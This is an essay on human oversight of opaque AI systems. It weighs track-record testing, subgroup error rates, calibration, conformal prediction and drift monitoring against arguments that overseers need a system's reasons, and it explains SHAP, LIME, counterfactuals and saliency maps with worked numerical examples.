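Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory called computational reliabilism to explain why track records can justify trust. Its main premise is that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A second premise is that people can establish reliability from outside the algorithm. It follows that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque tool's results, such as a recommended dose of chemotherapy, even though nobody can follow how it reached them.

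The theory takes its evidence of reliability from four places:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of how someone built it
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- the judgement of experts in the field

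Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods only move the opacity to another algorithm. Suppose a second algorithm draws a heat map for a flagged film. The radiologist now has an appealing picture, but no reason yet to believe that it represents what the tool did, because the second algorithm is opaque to her too.

This is a good argument against taking a heat map on trust, but by the standards of computational reliabilism, people could test the heat-map method from outside, as they test the tool, and trust it if it passed. The argument also doesn't apply to a scorecard of six questions, which a person can work through without a second algorithm.

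The two philosophers still give transparency a role. They suggest adding it to the indicators of reliability, and at one point they call it necessary for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it. Their advice for the clinic is closer to the limits view, since they say doctors need not fully understand an algorithm but should know the limitations of the models they rely on. They add that reliability varies between institutions, citing Watson for Oncology, a cancer-advice system that was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

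Justified belief is also not enough for action. Suppose an algorithm reliably predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Doctors who accept the prediction could still disagree about what to do. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find parts of the account compelling but still see reasons for fear, and they emphasize this gap between believing and acting. But the gap would remain even if the algorithm were fully transparent, because knowing how it calculated the risk does not settle how much risk from antibiotics is acceptable.

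### The standard for human colleagues

A radiologist who asks a colleague for a second opinion usually gets a sentence or two. She relies on it because she knows he is good, and she has no access to what went on in his head. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque AI hold it to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning as follows:

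1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, the complaint that they should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So the complaint is mistaken.

The evidence for the first premise is that people often decide by hunch and find reasons afterwards, and those reasons may not match the actual causes of their decisions. People seem to apply a double standard. In three experiments, participants demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms (Bonezzi, 2022).

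Hill attacks the second premise. He argues that human opacity is tolerable because the hidden processes are stable, similar from person to person, and fairly safe. Opaque AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so they may fail in ways no person would. His most dramatic example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but he also worries that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. The same difference appears in radiology. If a tired colleague overlooks a faint shadow, the radiologist understands the mistake because she has made it herself. But the tool might miss an obvious mass because the film's contrast is unusual, and nothing in her experience of people would prepare her for that.

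Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard, for two kinds of situation, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. Hill is right that she learns less from a short track record about a tool than about a colleague, but it does not follow that she needs the tool's reasons. Testing the tool on a much wider range of films might reveal its strange failures just as well.

Zerilli and colleagues only partly support the limits view. They argue for a lower standard of explanation, objecting to demands for the "architectural innards", but they still want algorithmic decisions explained as people explain theirs to each other, in terms of reasons.

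### Finding out where the tool fails

All of these arguments depend on good testing. *Trust in AI* (2022) proposes "behavior certificates", which would describe how a model behaves instead of how it works. It claims that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. "Sufficient" seems too strong, because testers learn only about the inputs they think to try. But a hospital can test a tool on its own films without seeing how the tool works, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on the provider's figures.

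To validate the X-ray tool, the hospital first fixes what it will use the tool for and on whom. It then collects films from that population, leaving out any that the developers used in training, and establishes who had disease by some better method, such as a CT scan or the agreement of several specialists. Finally it runs the tool and counts the errors. In medical testing, sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. (This sensitivity is a different quantity from the d′ of signal detection theory.)

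Suppose the hospital tests the tool on 1,000 films, 100 of which show disease, and finds that its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The tool flags 90 of the 100 diseased patients and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones. It clears the other 820 patients, 10 of whom have disease. A radiologist with only these overall figures knows that about one negative in 82 is wrong, but not which ones. To find the 10 missed patients, she would have to reread all 820 films, so the tool would have saved her little work.

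The hospital now splits the results by machine. It took 200 of the films with a portable scanner at the bedside and 800 in the X-ray room. If specificity is 90% for both, the errors look like this:

| | Portable scanner | X-ray room | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Patients with disease | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Diseased patients missed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 162 | 648 | 810 |
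| All negatives | 170 | 650 | 820 |
| Misses per 100 negatives | 4.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The tool's sensitivity is 97.5% in the X-ray room but only 60% at the bedside. If the radiologist rechecks the 170 portable films the tool marked negative, she reviews 8 of its 10 misses with about a fifth of the work of rechecking every negative. A random 170 negatives would include about two misses. She can do this without knowing why the tool does worse on portable films.

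Portable films may be harder for her to read as well, in which case she would catch fewer than the eight misses covered. The two misses from the X-ray room would also remain undetected among 650 negatives.

The subgroup figures are less certain than the overall ones because they rest on fewer patients. With 20 diseased patients, a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on portable X-rays runs from about 39% to 78%. Even the top of that range is far below the figure for the X-ray room, so the warning is sound, though the size of the gap is uncertain. In even smaller groups, a good result is weak evidence that the tool works well. If the test included only five diseased children, a tool that misses 40% of such cases would have about an 8% chance of catching all five.

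Someone also has to think of checking a subgroup, and the records have to show who belongs to it. The hospital could split its errors by machine only because it had recorded which machine took each film. If the tool fails on patients with a certain kind of implant and nobody has recorded who has one, the failure will be hidden in the average error rate.

### Confidence scores

Unlike a subgroup error rate, a confidence score applies to a single film. It is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches how often the tool is right. To test this, the hospital groups its validation films by score and compares the scores in each group with the patients' diagnoses. If 200 films scored about 0.8, about 160 of those patients should have disease. If only 120 do, the tool is overconfident, and the hospital or provider can correct the scale so that a raw score of 0.8 appears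 as 0.6.

Calibration alone does not make a tool useful. A tool that gave every patient a 10% chance of disease would be perfectly calibrated in this hospital, where 10% have it, but it would not help the radiologist decide whom to examine. Calibration can also fail when a tool is moved to a setting with a different disease rate. In the example, half of the flags are right (90 of 180). In a screening clinic where only 2% of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 18 correct flags and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients, so fewer than one flag in six would be right.

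### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the correct answer. Suppose the hospital wants the list to be right at least 90% of the time. It selects 99 films that were not used in training and whose diagnoses are known. For each film, it computes a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability the tool assigned to the correct diagnosis. It uses the 90th smallest score as the cut-off.

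If that cut-off is 0.7, the list for a new film includes every answer to which the tool gives a probability of at least 0.3. A film with a 0.9 probability of disease gets the single answer "disease". A film with a 0.6 probability gets both "disease" and "no disease", which amounts to saying that the tool cannot tell. In general, with n test films and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where

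k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is then

P(the list contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new film comes from the same source as the other 99, its strangeness score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and if it is, the correct answer is on the list. This proof requires exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the 100 films would not change their joint probabilities. It does not require the tool to be accurate or calibrated, though a poor tool produces more lists with both answers on them.

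The guarantee applies to the average across all films. Four-fifths of the films come from the X-ray room, so 97% coverage there and 62% at the bedside would satisfy it. The hospital can fix this by setting a separate cut-off for each location, if it has enough films from each.

The 90% guarantee can hold even when more than 10% of the lists with one answer are wrong. This matters for a design that Sterz and colleagues describe, in which the system acts alone when the list has one entry and passes the case to a person when it has more. Suppose 300 of 1,000 films get both possible answers. Those 300 lists cannot be wrong, so if 10% of all lists are wrong, the 100 errors all fall among the other 700. The system would then be wrong in about 14% of the cases it handled alone. A hospital that wants to automate those cases has to measure their error rate separately.

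### Deferring cases to a person

Passing uncertain cases to a person is called deferral, and a hospital can do it without conformal prediction. It sets one score below which the tool clears a film and another above which it flags it, and a radiologist reads everything in between with no verdict from the tool. A wider middle band catches more errors but takes more of her time. The hospital can use its validation films to see how many errors each extra hour of reading would catch, and choose accordingly. (How well people use confidence scores in practice is a separate, experimental matter.)

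Deferral by score can fail because the tool may be confident and wrong. If it gives very low scores to portable films that it wrongly reads as negative, those films fall below the lower cut-off and never reach the radiologist. Sending her every portable film the tool reads as negative would catch them, and that rule does not need a confidence score. The hospital therefore needs the subgroup error rates even if the tool's scores are well calibrated overall.

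### Watching for drift

Error rates go out of date because a tool's performance may drift when hospitals buy new scanners, providers update software or the patient population changes. Monitoring for this drift is part of the systemic layer of oversight. In the head CT example of Gaube and colleagues, clinical safety officers are responsible for it.

The easiest thing to track is how often the tool flags a film. In the example, it flags 180 per 1,000. If only chance were at work, that number would nearly always stay between about 144 and 216, so 240 flags should prompt an investigation. But this check can miss a serious failure. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, missed patients would triple from 10 to 30, but the tool would still flag 160 films, which is well within the normal range.

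To see that, the hospital has to look for misses among the patients the tool cleared. It could have a second radiologist reread 200 randomly chosen negatives each month. If she caught every miss in the sample, she would find an average of two or three a month while the tool was working normally and about seven after the drop. One month's count could be misleading, but several months of high counts would be strong evidence of a drop.

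### Conditions nobody tested

The main objection to the limits view is that stated limits hold only for conditions like those in which someone measured them. The table above describes one hospital's machines and patients, and the conformal guarantee no longer holds when new films stop resembling the old ones. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity matters in medical AI partly because it may undermine the aim of having a model that generalises. If nobody knows what the tool responds to, it is hard to predict where else it will be accurate.

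Defenders can reply that a hospital does not have to predict every failure if it can notice when conditions change. Before the tool gives a verdict, software can measure how much each new film differs from those used in development, for example by comparing the network's internal responses to them, and send outliers to a radiologist. This should work fairly well for a child's film given to a tool built for adults, or for a scanner that produces much darker images.

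It works badly when the films look familiar but their meaning has changed. A new infection might produce a pattern that the tool learned to treat as harmless, back when that was correct. The tool may also have learned a shortcut, relying on a feature that predicted disease in the training data but is not itself a sign of disease. The shortcut could stop working without any film looking odd.

Post-market monitoring, the second part of the reply, can catch some of these failures because it compares the tool's results with what happened to patients. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime. But the data come from real cases, so monitoring can reveal a failure only after the tool has made mistakes on patients. Suppose a new ward sees five diseased patients a month and the tool's sensitivity there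 is 60% instead of the expected 90%. The tool would miss about two patients a month instead of one every two months. It could take several months to be confident that something was wrong, and until then the radiologist's own reading of the film would be the only protection for the patients the tool missed.

Monitoring is even weaker when the outcome is never known. A hospital often learns eventually that a patient it cleared was ill, but a bank does not learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan, and an employer does not see how a rejected candidate would have done the job. The comparison with drug trials starts to fail here, because wrongful rejections leave no record. A bank could estimate how often they happen by lending to a small random sample of the people its system rejects and counting the defaults, at some cost, but a police force could not reasonably release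 a random sample of the people its system marks as dangerous.

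## The case that overseers need the system's reasons

When a bank wrongly rejects an applicant, no later record will show the mistake, so someone has to catch it at the time. Usually only the overseer can, and she sees only that one case. The view that overseers need the system's reasons is most persuasive in situations like this. It rests on four arguments, and different evidence would refute each one.

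### One case at a time

An error rate describes a group of cases and doesn't show whether the system is right about the one an overseer has to decide. The radiologist may know that about 5 in 100 of the portable films the tool marks negative actually show disease, but she still doesn't know whether the film on her screen is one of them.

In that form, the argument would also count against reasons, because reasons are about groups too. A white patch at the base of the lung is a reason to suspect disease only because patients whose X-rays show such patches often have it. The stronger version of the argument is that a reason places the case in a smaller and more relevant group than anyone had thought to count, and lets the overseer combine the system's output with what she knows from elsewhere.

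Suppose a risk tool gives a defendant a 20% chance of arrest within two years of release, and the judge knows a fact that doubles the odds. If the tool left that fact out, the odds go from 1:4 to 2:4, and the risk is 33%. If the tool already included it, the risk is still 20%, and a judge who adjusts the figure counts the fact twice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges have to add that themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know this.

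A list of inputs would fix the COMPAS problem, but such a list is closer to knowledge of the system's limits than to its reasons. It would not help with an X-ray, where the input is the whole film and the radiologist wants to know which part mattered. The argument fails if knowing the tool's reasons doesn't help the overseer predict its errors once she has the subgroup error rates, the confidence score and her own view of the case.

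### Right answers for bad reasons

A system can be right for a reason that will later stop holding. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts a study in which a model predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The asthma patients in the records were at lower risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment most, asthma patients would have received less of the care that had lowered their risk.

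Ordinary testing would miss this. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with aggressive treatment and 20% die without it, compared with 10% of other pneumonia patients. The model learns the 5% rate, which matches past records even when testers check the asthma patients separately. The error appears only after the hospital acts on the prediction. A doctor who could read the rule "asthma lowers the risk" would object at once.

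Rudin's example is a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the film, which describes the equipment rather than the lungs. She believes nobody could have overlooked this with an interpretable model, or even an explained one. But the researchers who built the network noticed it, so people can sometimes find such shortcuts in opaque models.

Performance figures can mislead. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite a model for fertility treatment whose reported score was too high because the test sample contained many obvious cases. They argue that people need to see a model's reasoning when they cannot trust its performance figures.

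A bad reason doesn't always lead to wrong predictions, though. The word "portable" will go on predicting disease as long as hospitals use portable scanners on their sickest patients. And a developer or a safety team could read the asthma rule just once, before the hospital starts using the model, so the argument is stronger for the systemic layer of oversight than for the radiologist at her screen. The argument would fail altogether if tests on deliberately varied data, such as films from other hospitals or films with the printed words covered, exposed bad reasons as reliably as reading them does. The asthma rule would be the hardest to catch this way, because the old records contain few asthma patients whom doctors did not treat aggressively.

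### Responsibility for the decision

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue from moral responsibility:

1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who is responsible for it. The prospect of blame makes people careful, and the victim deserves someone who can own up and make amends.
2. The developers and the buyers of a system often cannot be that person, because they could not have foreseen the particular error or had already built the best system possible. So a human should make the final decision.
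3. A person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the description that matters.
4. Someone who follows a recommendation without knowing the reasons behind it is often not in that position.
5. She therefore often needs an explanation.

The third step is a standard condition in moral philosophy. If someone flips a light switch and electrocutes her neighbour through a freak fault, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. For the fourth step, the paper imagines Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects a Black applicant named April because an accredited hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. If an explanation listed her university, hobbies and postcode as decisive, he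 might recognise that the university is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, and check how the system rated similar candidates.

This is a stricter account of the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues left vague. But an audit might help Herbert as much as an explanation would. If an audit showed him that the system ranked Black women well below comparable applicants, he would know that rejecting April might be discrimination. Baum and colleagues reply that testers often lack data on the relevant characteristics, and that overall statistics can look fine while a system treats some people badly. Those are practical obstacles, and the fourth step is much weaker where an employer can overcome them.

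The argument would fail if knowing a system's limits were generally enough for a person to know what she is doing, or if a legal liability rule would do as much for victims and for incentives without anyone being to blame. Baum and colleagues allow some exceptions. A self-driving car may leave no time for an explanation, and if it is much safer than a human driver, they think it may be right to accept the gap in responsibility.

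### Agree or redo the work

A reviewer who sees only a verdict can either accept it, adding nothing herself, or assess the case from scratch, which means the system has saved her no work. Lipton compares this with a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser just names a conference, the student cannot combine his knowledge with her own.

The problem is worst when the overseer and the system disagree. In another version of the hiring story, Herbert puts April in his top three and the system does not. Her grades, her experience and her foreign language are good but inconclusive reasons to choose her. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with exactly these strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. If the system gave a reason, such as April having less experience than the others,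 he could check it against her CV in a minute.

Baum and colleagues concede in a note that a track record can sometimes settle such disagreements. Suppose the question is simply whether a candidate is suitable, the system is right 95% of the time, Herbert is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.185

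Herbert and the system disagree in 18.5% of cases. The system is right in 77% of those (14.25% of all cases), so Herbert should give way. But if he always gives way, the final decisions are exactly the system's, and his oversight adds nothing. If he could use the system's reasons to settle every disagreement correctly, the only errors left would be those that both of them made, and accuracy would rise to 99.25%. If he and the system are equally accurate, the track record doesn't help, because each is right in half of the disagreements. In hiring, there may be no usable track record, since it is hard to establish who the best applicant was.

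The type of explanation matters too. The Spanish guide to the AI Act recommends counterfactual explanations, but Baum and colleagues doubt they are enough. Suppose Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. He still doesn't know whether the system counted the bribe against April or just stopped counting the degree in her favour, and he might agree with only one of these reasons.

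"Agree or redo" leaves out the option of redoing only the cases where the system is known to be weak, as the radiologist does when she rereads the portable films. The argument that overseers need reasons therefore fails if reviewers who see the system's reasons catch no more errors per hour than reviewers who have good data on its error rates, which only experiments can determine.

### The aims of explainable AI

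Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the need for explanation to goals that people cannot fully specify. They distinguish this problem from uncertainty that engineers can calculate, such as uncertainty about a missile's position, where an explanation would add little. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a bank may want its loan decisions to be fair in ways that it cannot turn into a formula. A clinical system might control cholesterol well in theory but ignore whether patients will take the drugs. Explanations are one way to make such gaps visible.

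This is a good answer to Krishnan's advice to test directly for whatever people care about, because tests leave out some of what they care about. But it has a clear limit, since Doshi-Velez and Kim say that explanation is unnecessary where errors have no serious consequences, or where people have studied a problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, and the stakes in the second are high. A defender of the limits view could argue that a well-tested X-ray tool needs no explanation either.

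The largest early effort was the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its intended users as people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which recommendations to follow up. DARPA wanted systems to explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. The programme set much of the agenda for explainable AI, and its goals included helping users understand a system's limits as well as its reasons.

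Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. They followed three strategies:

- deep explanation, which changes a neural network so that it learns features people can understand or generates explanations itself
- interpretable models, which have a structure that people can follow
- model induction, which experiments on an opaque model from outside and infers a simpler approximation

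The plan was to have people do tasks with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. Evaluators would measure how satisfied people were, how well they understood the system and did the task, and whether they trusted the system appropriately.

By July 2021 about 12,700 people had taken part, according to slides by DARPA's Matt Turek (Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*). They preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. An overseer would hope for that last finding, but the slides give no effect sizes, so we can't tell how much weight it deserves. In one study, radiologists who saw example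 images were better at predicting the output of an algorithm for detecting collapsed lungs than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. They had learned to anticipate the algorithm, but not necessarily to know when to overrule it.

Researchers in explainable AI still present their methods as a way to support oversight. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, describe a tool that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care. Coordinators use it when they need to free a bed, and the team added explanations to overcome problems of acceptance and trust. Developers can reasonably want both, but a coordinator who accepts wrong predictions more readily is a worse overseer. Hummel and colleagues also acknowledge that explainable AI alone cannot meet all of the AI Act's obligations.

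### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton warned in 2016 that "interpretability" refers to several different things, and that researchers often claim it without saying which they mean. The four arguments do not all require the same kind of interpretability.

| Sense | What a person can do | Where it would help an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time | Checking a single output and taking responsibility for it |
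| Decomposability | Give a plain meaning to every input and parameter | Spotting a bad rule, such as the one about asthma |
| Algorithmic transparency | Understand how the training method behaves, for example that it will reach a unique solution | Hardly at all in a single case |
| Post hoc interpretability | Get useful information about an output without knowing the mechanism | Settling a disagreement, if the information is accurate |

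No type of model has all of these automatically. Lipton points out that a linear model with a huge number of terms, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A person could also read the weights in a linear model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In a model of flu risk, for example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

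### Rudin's stronger demand

Rudin wants to replace opaque models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining them. Her main argument is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the overseer does not know which cases those are.

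It also isn't enough for a second model to match a tool's outputs. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the US data, so a second model could closely imitate a recidivism tool and produce the explanation "predicted arrest because he is Black", even though the tool never used race.

This argument is slightly too strong. People's explanations to each other also leave things out, and Baum and colleagues think an approximation can still convey a system's most important reasons. But the argument rightly puts the burden on whoever offers the explanation to show that it is accurate enough.

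Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She doubts that companies will do this voluntarily, because it is hard to charge for a formula that fits on a card.

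A model that uses more inputs also creates more chances for data-entry errors, which are separate from any flaw in its logic. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 5% of those with five entries.

However, Rudin and colleagues say that people probably don't need an interpretable model when they can verify or correct the result afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart. On that account, a radiologist who can see whether the tool is right needs its reasons less than a recruiter does.

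### A scorecard worked by hand

A scoring system is the simplest kind of interpretable model. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A patient who scores above 1 screens positive and may need a test at a clinic. Here it is applied to two invented patients.

| Item | Points | Woman, 62, high blood pressure, BMI 33 | Man, 61, normal blood pressure, BMI 24 |
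|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Body mass index (BMI) 30 or over | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| BMI 40 or over | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Female | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 4 |

Both patients screen positive with the same total, but an overseer would check different things for each. If the woman's high blood pressure is a recording error, her total drops to 0 and she screens negative, so her blood pressure is worth measuring again. The man's blood pressure makes no difference because his result depends entirely on his age.

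She can also examine the rule. Any one of the first three items is enough to make a man positive, so every man of 60 or over goes for a test. A woman needs 8 points from the other items to outweigh the −6. A woman of 50 with normal blood pressure and a BMI of 45 scores −2 and screens negative. A doctor might find that result hard to accept, and she could discover it in a few minutes without any patient data. She can also see what the card leaves out. If a patient's husband says she stops breathing at night, the doctor knows that the score doesn't already include this.

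She cannot learn from the card how often it is wrong. Somebody has to test it on patients, as they would test a neural network, so even a fully interpretable model does not replace knowledge of its limits.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

If interpretable models are less accurate, Rudin's rule could harm the people it is meant to protect. Gunning and Aha saw an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, and illustrated it with a chart they called notional, which placed neural networks at one end and decision trees at the other. Rudin objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. The evidence for such a tension differs a good deal by type of data.

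Rudin's case is strong for tabular data, which consist of meaningful columns such as age, income or number of past arrests. On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule model based on age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for explained black boxes, but interpretable models did just as well. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Seeing what a model was doing helped the team find mistakes in the data, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of algorithm did.

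Interpretable models sometimes appear less accurate because the methods used to build them are poor. On one classic test dataset, a decision-tree method from 1984 produced a tree with 16 end points that was right on 69% of new cases. A modern method found a tree with nine end points that was right on 73%.

Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that many different models usually fit a finite dataset about equally well, and that if this set of models is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple one. But nothing guarantees a large set for any particular task. Rudin and colleagues also accept that making a model extremely small nearly always reduces its accuracy.

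The case is weaker for images and text. A pixel or word means little alone, so nobody can write a five-line scorecard for X-rays. Rudin's alternative is a neural network that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images. It might identify a bird as a sparrow because the head and throat look like those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from, but they are much less interpretable than the scorecard. A radiologist could see that the network had matched a patch of lung with a patch from an earlier pneumonia case, but could not work out by hand why the network rated them as similar. Rudin and colleagues offer little comparable evidence for text. In work on medical records over time, Lipton found that linear models could approach a neural network's accuracy only with heavily engineered inputs, which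 made the linear models harder to understand.

These accuracy results date from 2021 or earlier, so they cannot show how interpretable models compare with the opaque models of 2026. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* draws on 2025 results showing that popular explanation methods reveal little about a sufficiently complex model. This makes it riskier to choose an opaque model for tabular data and hope to explain it later, but it doesn't show that a simple model would be as accurate. Rudin's weaker rule would settle that question separately for each task.

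A comparison of models under human oversight should count the errors that remain after review, not just each model's accuracy. Suppose an opaque model makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases and its overseer catches 20% of them, which leaves 24. An interpretable model makes 50, but its overseer can follow the reasoning and catches 60%, which leaves 20. The less accurate model then does less harm, provided the overseer does not also overrule many correct outputs. If the overseer catches only 40%, 30 errors remain and the opaque model is better.

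## Whether explanations reveal how a model works

All four arguments for giving overseers a system's reasons assume that the reasons are true. If a heat map marks a patch of lung that the X-ray tool ignored, the radiologist will check the wrong area and may feel reassured. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Since nobody can read an opaque model directly, providers usually rely on post hoc methods, which produce an explanation after the model has made its prediction.

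These methods can mislead an overseer in two ways. Some produce much the same picture whatever model they are applied to. Others compute exactly what their formula specifies, but people misinterpret the result. Recognising this second problem requires knowing what the formula computes.

### SHAP

SHAP divides a prediction among the features that went into it. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

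Suppose a bank's model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan from two facts: whether they have a steady job and whether they have savings. It gives a 40% chance of repayment to people with neither, 50% to people with savings only, 60% to people with a job only and 90% to people with both. If the four groups are equally common, the average prediction is 60%. For an applicant with both, SHAP has to account for the 30-point difference between that average and the model's prediction of 90%.

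The first step is to fix some of one applicant's features, let the others vary as they do among all applicants, and average the model's predictions.

| Features fixed | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Job | 75% |
| Savings | 70% |
| Job and savings | 90% |

The second step is to add her features one at a time, in every possible order. If the job comes first, it adds 15 points and savings add another 15. If savings come first, they add 10 and the job adds 20. A feature's SHAP value is its average contribution over these orders, so the job gets 17.5 points and savings get 12.5, which add up to 30.

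For feature j in a model with d features, the general formula is

Φ_j(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}, x) − v(S, x) ]

Here S runs over every set of features that leaves out j, and v is the average prediction with the features in S fixed, as in the table. The factorial term is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features, both weights are ½. With 20 features, the value for each feature is an average over more than half a million sets, so software often estimates it from a sample.

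The 17.5 points are the job's correct share of the difference between this applicant and the average one, but if she lost her job, the model would give her 50%, a drop of 40 points. The job's SHAP value would fall by 35 points, from 17.5 to −17.5, and the value for savings would fall from 12.5 to 7.5, even though her savings had not changed. Each feature's value can depend on all the other features, unless the model simply adds up separate contributions.

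A SHAP value of zero also doesn't mean the model ignores a feature. Suppose the bank compares the applicant only with people who have steady jobs, half of whom have savings. The average prediction is now 75%, so her job gets a value of 0 and her savings get 15. The model hasn't changed, and losing her job would still lower her prediction by 40 points.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* shows how SHAP values might mislead a doctor. A model for heart disease gives a 43-year-old patient a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. The doctor could plot the values for many patients, see that they rise with age, and conclude that the model would rate this patient as higher risk if he were older. For one of the paper's models, the values for similar patients do rise with age, but the prediction for this patient falls when only his age increases.

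LIME, another popular method, explains a model's prediction for a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear formula to those predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They describe how the model treats the altered copies, which may not resemble any real person.

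### Counterfactual explanations

Spain's AI agency recommends counterfactual explanations. In its ideal form, such an explanation is the smallest change v to a case x that makes the model's answer for x + v differ from its answer for x. Someone has to decide how to measure "smallest", for example how many dollars of savings count as much as a year of age.

*We Need Explanation Cards* describes a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank rejects her and tells her that it would have approved the loan if her balance had been $14,000. If the method worked, the model would indeed approve someone who had $14,000 in the account and matched her in every other respect.

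She is likely to read more into the counterfactual. She might plan to earn $5,000 more each year, save all of it, and apply again in two years. But the counterfactual covers only a 32-year-old earning $50,000, and by then she will be 34 with a higher income. It also doesn't guarantee that a balance of $15,000 would be enough. Her plan's assumptions are reasonable if the model behaves smoothly, but she cannot tell from the explanation whether it does.

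Most software also stops searching once it finds a reasonably close case with a different answer, instead of finding the nearest one. If the case were guaranteed to be the nearest, she would know that the bank would reject every closer case too.

### Saliency maps

Saliency maps are the heat maps that radiologists may see laid over a film. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. Software colours the pixels with the largest values. If a model's score is 3 times the brightness of the first pixel plus the brightness of the second, the gradient is (3, 1), and the first pixel gets the stronger colour.

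Gradient maps of a large network tend to look noisy, so researchers have developed many variants:

- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.
- Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network.
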